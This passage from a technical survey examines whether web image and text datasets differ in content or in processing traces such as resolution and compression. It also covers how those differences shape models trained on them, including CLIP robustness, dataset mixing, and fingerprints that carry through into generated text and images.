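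Even if image size contributes a lot, content may too, because the two may be correlated. If every product photograph on the web were small and every landscape large, a classifier could reach the same accuracy from either clue. Networks trained on such images would probably learn both, and would classify a small texture as a DataComp image, as the real networks did.

The border between S and N is also less clear than the notation suggests. A sunset photo is orange because of its subject, but the orange is also a colour statistic. A plain white background is part of the composition of a shop picture, yet a network can detect it without recognising anything.

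### Clustering instead of classifying

Nobody can observe S directly, so Saleknia and Sabokrou use DINOv2 features in its place. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels or captions. It was trained to produce the same features for different crops, sizes and colourings of one picture, which should make the features depend mainly on content.

They compress each image's features to 20 numbers and sort the images with k-means, a method that places k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves every centre to the middle of its images, and repeats. For YCD they set k to 3. The method never learns which dataset an image came from. Afterwards they pair the three clusters with the three datasets in whichever way gives the most matches, and report the share of images that match:

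accuracy = max over pairings π of (1/N) · Σ 1[cⱼ = π(ĉⱼ)]

Here N is the number of images, cⱼ is the dataset of image j, ĉⱼ is its cluster, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise.

The result on YCD was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With WIT and LAION added, it was 31.47%, compared with 20%. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe these figures as near chance and conclude that most of the separation between the collections disappears without the dataset labels. The YCD result is close to the volunteers' 45.4%, but they draw no conclusion from this, and it may be a coincidence.

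The method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy and the breeds in a set of pet photographs with 84.1%. Larger versions of DINOv2 raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96.4%, but left YCD at about 46%. Features from a different network gave 47.3% on YCD, and other clustering methods gave 44% to 47%. Without the compression step, accuracy on YCD was only 40.0%. So the low score on YCD doesn't come from one unlucky choice of model or clustering method.

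### Why low clustering accuracy doesn't mean equal content

All these checks share a weakness, because clustering finds the largest differences among pictures, and those needn't be the differences between datasets. People chose the classes of CIFAR-10 to be obviously different things, such as cats and trucks, but a web collection mixes thousands of subjects, most of which also occur in the other collections.

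Suppose two datasets have 1,000 pictures each, and in both of them half the pictures show animals and half show vehicles. The only difference is the setting:

| | Animals outdoors | Animals indoors | Vehicles outdoors | Vehicles indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Dataset B | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |

Animals and vehicles differ more in appearance than dogs indoors and dogs outdoors do, so a method that makes two clusters will probably separate animals from vehicles. Each cluster then holds 500 pictures from each dataset, and the best pairing of clusters with datasets gets 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier that uses the setting gets 800 of 1,000 right in each dataset, or 80%. The total variation distance between the datasets is 0.6, all of it due to content, and the clustering score reflects none of it.

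The same pictures can be sensibly grouped in many ways, and Liu (2026), in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, proposes finding several of these groupings automatically. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, warn that a dataset's class labels may not match its actual clusters. K-means can do badly even when classes are easy to tell apart. It falls far behind newer clustering methods on image tests that are easy for classifiers, according to *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods* (2024).

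Saleknia and Sabokrou partly anticipated this objection by varying the number of clusters from 2 to 10. In the example above, four clusters could separate the settings as well as the subjects, and the match with the datasets would improve. To compare different numbers of clusters they used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the clusters reveal nothing about the dataset and 100 when the two groupings are identical:

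NMI = 100 · 2I / (H(datasets) + H(clusters))

I is the information that an image's cluster gives about its dataset, and each H is the information needed to specify a dataset or a cluster. In the example, NMI would rise from 0 with two clusters to about 19 with four. On YCD it stayed between 6 and 9, and Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that finer clusters reveal no further differences in content.

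But H(clusters) grows with the number of clusters, which pushes NMI down. A flat NMI can therefore hide a rise in I. If the clusters are about equal in size, H(clusters) is log₂ k, and one can work back from the reported values:

| Clusters | NMI | Implied information about the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.02 | 0.12 bits |
| 3 | 6.60 | 0.10 bits |
| 5 | 6.50 | 0.13 bits |
| 8 | 6.54 | 0.15 bits |
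| 10 | 7.43 | 0.18 bits |

By this estimate, dividing the images into ten clusters gives about 70% more information about an image's dataset than dividing them into three. The amount is small compared with the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three datasets with certainty, but it was still growing at ten clusters. Ten is very few for collections that cover most of what people photograph, draw and sell.

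To the extent that DINOv2's features capture only content, the 46.95% is therefore best read as a minimum for the accuracy a classifier can reach using content. The method doesn't measure how much higher that accuracy could be.

### What the DINOv2 features reveal with labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou also used the dataset labels to train classifiers on the same features. These classifiers can detect smaller differences that clustering misses. A linear probe reached 66.91% on YCD. If the features encoded only content, this would show that content separates the collections fairly well.

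A further test shows that the features hold more than content. They enlarged DataComp images with SwinIR, a model that adds plausible fine detail, and tried to tell the enlarged copies from the originals. The two versions show the same things, so a measure of content alone should score 50%:

| Method | YCD | Originals against enlarged copies |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Clustering | 46.95% | 50.01% |
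| Linear probe on frozen features | 66.91% | 76.61% |
| Further training of DINOv2's last stage | 85.67% | 95.36% |

The linear probe detected the copies 76.61% of the time, so its 66.91% accuracy on YCD could come from content, resolution or both.

Clustering passed this test, and Saleknia and Sabokrou take that as proof that it is reliable. But an image and its copy have nearly the same features, so they nearly always end up in the same cluster, which forces the score to 50%. The indoor and outdoor pictures in the constructed example also gave 50%, even though they differed in content. The test shows that clustering ignores small differences in the features, whatever their cause.

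### The evidence from captions

The classifier that read only LLaVA's long descriptions of YCD images, without seeing the images, reached 66.1% accuracy, about 19 points higher than clustering. That result would need another explanation if the collections hardly differed in content.

Captions could still reveal something about image resolution, since LLaVA might describe blurry pictures more vaguely or read product names only in sharp ones. No experiment has measured how much they reveal. The effect would have to be large to explain most of the 33-point gain over guessing, because captions mostly describe what is in the picture.

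In another experiment, Zeng, Yin and Liu used SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, to generate images from the short captions, then trained a classifier on those images. Because the same model made every image in the same way, traces of the original files' resizing could reach the classifier only through the words in the captions. The classifier still identified the source dataset 58.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% when working from the short captions themselves. Words like "blurry" could still have carried information about resizing, but the result shows that the datasets differ in visible subject matter even when all the images are made the same way.

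Researchers could fairly easily test how much the captions reveal about image size. They could shrink all the images to the same small size before LLaVA describes them, and see whether accuracy falls. They could also try to predict an image's original size from its caption within a single collection.

The autoencoder result, by contrast, is weak evidence about size, because a picture that was soft before the rebuilding would still be soft afterwards.

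### Cameras and compression

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence that networks pick up invisible traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, they froze 47 pretrained vision models and trained linear classifiers on the features to recognise how a picture was processed or taken.

In one test, each image was kept at its original size, or its height and width were halved or doubled. Every model then resized the image to its own input size. With features from the best CLIP-type models, the classifier still identified which treatment an image had received more than 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did as well at distinguishing three degrees of sharpening, and six JPEG settings, where guessing gets 17%. This confirms the mechanism that Saleknia and Sabokrou rely on, in models that were not trained to detect it.

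The camera used to take a photograph also leaves a detectable trace in the image. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data and hid the central 95% of each, so that the models could hardly use the subject. With every CLIP-type model, a classifier could still identify the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, and with some models more than 30%, compared with 11% by guessing.

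Models trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, generally kept fewer traces of processing, which supports Saleknia and Sabokrou's choice of features. A likely reason is that DINOv2's training images were randomly recoloured, greyed and blurred. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on YFCC images with similar changes, the traces became much weaker. This can't be the whole reason, because SigLIP was trained without such changes and still holds less information about JPEG settings than other CLIP-type models do.

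These results also support Saleknia and Sabokrou's broader point that classifiers will switch to another superficial clue whenever researchers remove one. Even if all the images were the same size, collections from such different sources would very probably still differ in compression, sharpening and cameras.

A difference in nuisance N can still harm a model if it correlates with the subject, as it would if shops mostly posted small, heavily compressed pictures. Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in the feature space. Accuracy hardly changed when they assigned JPEG settings at random, but it fell markedly for some models, mostly CLIP-type ones, when pictures of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting and pictures of the right class did not. They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, and used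 each photograph to search for its partner. A model with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85% when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the query.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

Saleknia and Sabokrou's article doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, and apparently no one has published a reply or replication so far. They offer their data and code on request. A replication should keep each picture's proportions, because Saleknia and Sabokrou seem to have resized images straight to squares. This squeezes wide pictures and stretches tall ones, which may have given their networks a clue to the original shape that Liu and He's networks did not have.

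The simplest useful experiment is to train a classifier on only the original height and width of each file, which would show how accurately size alone identifies an image's dataset. If it reached 60% on YCD, size alone could not explain an accuracy of 85%. If it reached 85%, the size explanation would be much stronger, though a classifier using only image content might still be nearly as accurate.

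One could also repeat the texture test with real photographs, by shrinking YFCC landscapes to 100 pixels and having a network trained on YCD classify them. If it classifies most of them as DataComp images, size outweighs content in its decisions. The reverse is true if it still classifies them as YFCC images.

The most direct test would be to match each CC image with a YFCC image and a DataComp image of the same height, width and compression setting, then train a new classifier on the matched sets. If accuracy stayed near 80%, that would rule out size and compression as the main explanation. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because matching changes the content as well. For example, CC has no images as small as DataComp's smallest, so matching would exclude all of those, and perhaps with them many of the product shots that make DataComp distinctive. To separate the two effects, researchers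 could draw a second sample with the same mix of subjects as the matched one but with the original differences in size, and compare the accuracies.

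## How the choice of web dataset changes the trained model

Two web datasets may be easy to tell apart because of their subjects, their image sizes or both. The difference matters in practice only if it changes the models trained on them. To test this directly, researchers can train the same kind of model on each dataset and compare the results.

### CLIP on six sources

When Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, they had compared only YFCC with ImageNet's pictures. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six web sources:

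| Source | Image-text pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 14.8 million | Flickr uploads |
| LAION | 15.5 million | Common Crawl pairs that passed a CLIP filter |
| CC | 9.6 million | Web images with alt-text |
| RedCaps | 11.9 million | Posts from 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, mostly photographs and few of people |
| Shutterstock | 15.5 million | Stock photographs and illustrations |
| WIT | 5.0 million | Wikipedia images with English text |

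They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on each source separately. They varied the number of pairs and the length of training to get models of different accuracy from each source. They plotted each model's accuracy on a changed test set against its accuracy on ImageNet. The models from one source fell close to a line, and a higher line means greater effective robustness.

On ImageNetV2, the six lines were nearly the same. On ImageNet-Sketch, the Shutterstock models did best, and on ObjectNet, the RedCaps models were the most robust. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, CC and Shutterstock did much better than the rest. No source was best on every test set. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness either, since models trained on Wikipedia's images did not always beat those trained on sources with hardly any filtering.

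Shutterstock leads on sketches because the site sells many icons and vector drawings, and the LAION experiments showed how much CLIP depends on having renditions in its training data. RedCaps may do well on ObjectNet because Reddit users photograph their belongings at home, at whatever angle is convenient, but nobody has tested that.

These lines use ImageNet as the only baseline so, as Shi and colleagues object, a source unlike ImageNet may look more robust than it is. But that error would favour the same source on every changed test set, because its models' ImageNet accuracy is the same in each comparison. It can't explain why one source leads on sketches and another on ObjectNet.

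The models were also trained on much less data than OpenAI's CLIP, with at most 15 million pairs from any one source, compared with 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues expect the lines to hold at larger scales, as they did in earlier experiments with random subsets of a dataset, but did not check this for their own six sources.

### What mixing does

Nguyen and colleagues found that training CLIP on a mixture of sources did not combine the sources' strengths. When they used 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the mixture's line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs left the line in almost the same place, and changing the ratio moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. A model trained on all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each changed set than a model trained on the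 best single source for that set, because the weaker sources diluted the strongest.

They found the same pattern when they averaged the outputs of separate models. When they averaged the class scores of a model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION, the combined predictions fell on the line of a single model trained on the equal mixture. This also worked when they combined a model trained on both YFCC and LAION with one trained on CC. A dataset builder can therefore estimate how a new source would change the line without retraining on the whole collection.

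### A simple model of dilution

Nguyen and colleagues also derived dilution mathematically for a much simpler task with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. The two classes lie on opposite sides of zero along some direction θ, with random noise added. A linear classifier estimates this direction from n training examples. A test set t has its own direction θₜ, which may differ from the training set's. For large n and d, the classifier's accuracy follows

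Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = cos(θₜ, θ) · ρₜ · ρ · √(n/d) / ξ

The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns accuracy into a score that is 0 at 50% and 1 at about 84%. The cosine is 1 when the training and test directions agree. ρ and ρₜ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in the training and test data, respectively, and ξ is the extra randomness of the training method.

Dividing the score on a changed test set (2) by the score on the original one (1) gives the slope of the line:

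slope = cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁)

The number of examples and the training method cancel out of the slope, so changing them moves a model along its line but not off it. Only the direction θ of the training data can change the slope. For a mixture of two sources, θ is the weighted average of their directions, so the slope must lie between the two sources' slopes.

A lower line doesn't always mean lower accuracy, though. Suppose 15 million examples from source A give scores of 1.0 on photographs and 0.8 on sketches, while 15 million from source B give 1.0 and 0.4. If the two sources are equally noisy, a mixture of the same size has the average score on each test. Doubling the number of examples multiplies both scores by √2:

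| Training set | Slope | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 15 million | 0.8 | 84% | 79% |
| B, 15 million | 0.4 | 84% | 66% |
| Half A, half B, 15 million in total | 0.6 | 84% | 73% |
| All of A and B, 30 million | 0.6 | 92% | 80% |

The largest training set has a lower slope than A alone, but it gives higher accuracy on both tests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend against sampling at random from every available source. That advice is sound when the number of training examples is fixed, as it is when there is more data than anyone can train on. When good images are limited, adding a weaker source may still improve accuracy.

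The model has only two classes and a linear classifier, so it shows that dilution can arise from simple averaging, but not that this happens in CLIP. Its agreement with the experiments is still encouraging, especially with the finding that doubling the mixture did not change its line.

### Selecting images within a source

The same mathematics suggests that filtering can improve a source. Suppose builders filter the raw data with a model that is more robust than one trained on that data would be, and are more likely to keep examples that agree with it. A model trained on the filtered data will then have a higher slope than one trained on the raw data, but not higher than the filtering model's.

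The proof offers a possible reason why LAION's CLIP filter worked. It requires OpenAI's CLIP to be more robust than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl images, but Nguyen and colleagues left open whether it was.

A year later, DataComp tested data selection in a controlled experiment. Gadre and colleagues provided a pool of 12.8 billion largely unfiltered image-text pairs and a fixed training procedure, so that teams could compete on their choice of data alone. They scored each model on 38 test sets. Training on their best selection, about a ninth of the pool, raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points over training on the whole pool.

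But the result does not confirm the theorem about filtering, because a gain in ImageNet accuracy is not the same as a higher line. The selection also favoured pictures that resemble ImageNet's, so ImageNet was the test most likely to improve. In the 2025 study of 100 billion pairs, a CLIP filter improved results on Western-centric tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' earlier recommendation to judge every training set on several different test sets.

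### The cross-dataset test with web collections

The web collections share no labels like the cars and people of the 2011 cross-dataset test, so Liu and He used a task that needs none. They trained networks with MoCo v3, a contrastive method like SimCLR, to match two altered copies of an image among copies of other images. The loss is lower when the network picks out the right partner more clearly. In the table, each row is a training set and each column a test set. The figures show how much higher the loss on held-out images was than that of the test dataset's own network, except in the last column, which gives the average loss itself:

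| Trained on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 0 | 0.443 | 0.896 | 0.341 | 0.985 | 0.284 | 2.251 |
| CC | 0.210 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.270 | 0.095 | 0.228 | 1.912 |
| DataComp | 0.455 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.419 | 0.022 | 0.281 | 1.977 |
| WIT | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.466 | 0 | 0.509 | 0.262 | 2.050 |
| LAION | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.015 | 0.494 | 0 | 0.355 | 2.022 |
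| ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.318 | 0.268 | 0.415 | 0.454 | 0 | 2.032 |
| Equal mixture | 0.179 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.118 | 1.871 |

On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. Networks averaged a loss of 1.76 on images from their own dataset and 2.10 on images from the other five. On LAION images, the network trained on LAION had a loss of 1.779, and the one trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.764. A plausible reason is that YFCC has few of the product pictures and graphics that appear often in Common Crawl, the source of LAION's images.

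DataComp and LAION, the pair that classifiers separate least accurately, are nearly interchangeable as training sets. Switching between them raises the loss by only about 0.02. For other pairs, how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart poorly predicts how much the loss rises. A classifier separates CC from DataComp quite reliably, yet a network trained on CC has a loss on DataComp images only 0.113 higher than a network trained on DataComp. For a network trained on YFCC, the difference is 0.896.

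The increase in loss also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. When tested on CC, a network trained on YFCC has a loss 0.443 higher than one trained on CC. When tested on YFCC, a network trained on CC has a loss 0.210 higher than one trained on YFCC. The total variation distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so neither it nor any other symmetric measure could predict this difference.

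### What the losses measure

The loss measures how well a network matches altered copies of a picture, which is only a proxy for how useful the network is. A network may match copies by their sharpness or compression, so part of the advantage of training on the same source could come from cues unrelated to recognising objects. The loss also depends on how similar the other images are. Matching a shoe among a thousand shoes is harder than matching it among landscapes, so losses on different datasets are hard to compare.

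The size of the penalty depends on the surrogate too. Liu and He repeated the experiment with MAE, which fills in hidden parts of an image. On each dataset, the network trained on that dataset again had the lowest loss or tied for the lowest, but the gaps were much smaller. On LAION images, the loss was 0.314 after training on LAION and 0.332 after training on YFCC, which is 6% higher, compared with 55% in the contrastive test. The two losses have different scales, so we can't tell from these percentages which test is closer to the truth, and neither percentage measures how many objects a network would misidentify.

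The 2011 experiment used crude detectors, but it measured something people wanted. A modern equivalent would be to label the same few hundred kinds of object in all six collections, train a classifier on each collection, and compare the classifiers' accuracy on the other five. Until someone does this, the table is good evidence that the source of the training images changes what a network learns, but weak evidence of how much the change would matter to a user.

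### Why a mixture can be both diluted and best on average

The equal mixture in the table takes a sixth of its images from each dataset, so it is no larger than the other training sets. Training on it gives the lowest average loss, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for CC, the best single source. Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce dataset bias. Their results are compatible with those in *Quality Not Quantity*, although that paper's advice sounds like the opposite.

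The mixture doesn't have the lowest loss on any single dataset. It comes second on four of them and third on DataComp and LAION, where the networks trained on those two sources both beat it. Nguyen and colleagues' mixture also lost to the best source on each changed set. The mixture here still does better on average because each single-source network does well on its own images but badly on some of the others, while the mixture is never far behind. Its loss averages 0.11 above that of each dataset's own network, compared with 0.34 for networks trained on a different source, so taking a sixth of the training images from the matching dataset removed about two thirds of the penalty.

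The two experiments also use different measures. Effective robustness subtracts the accuracy that a model's ImageNet score predicts, but Liu and He's average loss is not adjusted this way. Their mixture model was trained on some images from every source in the test, whereas none of Nguyen and colleagues' shifted test sets came from the sources they mixed. The average loss therefore doesn't show that the mixture model would do better on a seventh collection that it wasn't trained on.

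### The same tests with text

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied seven datasets used to train language models, all drawn from Common Crawl. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb use fairly simple rules to remove duplicates and low-quality text. DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 add a light filter based on similarity to Wikipedia. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu use trained models to select text, and FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages.

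Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model, with 160 million parameters, to name the source of a single text. They used about 160 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each collection for training and 8,192 unseen texts from each for testing:

| Collections | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 33.3% | 74.8% |
| RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu | 33.3% | 89.8% |
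| The five without trained filters | 20.0% | 60.7% |
| C4 and FineWeb | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| C4 and DolmaCC (the hardest pair) | 50.0% | 69.4% |

Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then tried to tell the two apart. They averaged 63% accuracy on 100 texts. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the classifier scored 24 points higher, which suggests that people miss many clues in text, as the volunteers did with images.

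Formatting gives away some of the sources. The program that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text often put blank lines between sentences, which helps explain why a classifier separates it from any other collection at least 97% of the time. For C4 and FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel measured how much depends on such clues by altering all the texts and training a new classifier:

| Treatment of the C4 and FineWeb texts | Accuracy |
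|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites each sentence and keeps the format | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites the text freely | 79.5% |
| A program strips line breaks, lists and special spacing | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites the text and avoids such formatting | 66.0% |

Formatting matters more than exact wording, since rewording alone lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. But the classifier was still 16 points above chance after a rewrite that changed both. The remaining clues probably include subject matter. When GPT-4o-mini sorted samples by topic, it labeled more of them as advertising in C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb than in the collections with further filtering.

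To see whether these differences affect a trained model, Mansour and Heckel trained a separate language model on each collection and another on an equal mixture of them, using 3.2 billion tokens for each model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

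On each collection, the model trained on it had the lowest perplexity, and the model trained on the mixture came second. On DolmaCC, the mixture model scored 32.0 and DolmaCC's own model 31.9, though only a seventh of the mixture model's training text came from DolmaCC. The mixture model did best of all the models on two benchmarks from outside the seven collections. It scored 42.7 on WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles, and 41.2 on Paloma, which covers sources from Twitter to academic papers. The best single-source models scored 44.6 and 42.2.

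Training on a mixture of text datasets helped on text from other sources, at least with small models. This makes the same result more likely for images but doesn't replace testing it on them. Perplexity is also a surrogate for usefulness, with a weakness much like that of the contrastive loss. On DCLM-Baseline text, the model trained on that dataset had a perplexity of 32.3, while the other single-source models had perplexities between 45.4 and 57.2. Some of that gap may come from the DCLM-Baseline model learning where the dataset puts blank lines, which would hardly make it more useful.

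### Images and text made by trained models

A model's training data may leave traces in the images it generates. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* describes a test of this with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. Zeng, Yin and Liu trained a separate model on each of YFCC, CC and DataComp, without captions. They then trained a classifier to tell which model had made a picture. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a classifier given the same amount of training to tell which dataset a real image came from.

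Most of what distinguishes the three datasets could therefore survive in the generated pictures. But the classifier was trained only on generated pictures, so it may have relied partly on quirks of the three generators, since even generators of the same design may develop different flaws in training. A useful control would be to train three generators on three random samples of YFCC. Because the training data would be equivalent, any success in telling their pictures apart would have to come from differences between the generators.

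Mansour and Heckel avoided this problem by training their classifier only on original text. They took three public language models, each trained on one collection: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with a single token and used the classifier to predict which collection the output resembled. It was correct 89.15% of the time, compared with 89.76% on original text. Because the classifier could not have learned patterns specific to the generators, this is much stronger evidence that differences between datasets carry over into models.

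When Mansour and Heckel trained a new classifier on the generated texts instead, accuracy rose to 95.59%. They think the increase comes from characteristics of the individual language models. The same effect could have raised the 77.6% accuracy for generated images, although those three generators shared a design.

Being able to identify a model's training dataset from its output doesn't make that output worse. DCLM-7B may be easy to identify partly because it copies the blank lines in its training data, which only affects layout. FineWeb-Edu's model may be easy to identify partly because it writes about science, which does limit what it tends to produce. Zeng, Yin and Liu warn that if people train further models on generated data, the original dataset's bias could persist or even grow, but they did not test this by training a second generation of models.

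Later training weakens these traces without removing them. Mansour and Heckel tested versions of Falcon-7B and DCLM-7B that were further trained to follow instructions. A classifier trained to distinguish original RefinedWeb text from DCLM-Baseline text identified the source of these models' output 89.1% of the time, down from 97.4% for the versions without that training.

Further training can also make a model's answers more like another model's. Mansour and Heckel trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. A strong classifier could tell the two models' answers to other prompts apart 97.4% of the time before this training and 79.8% of the time after it.
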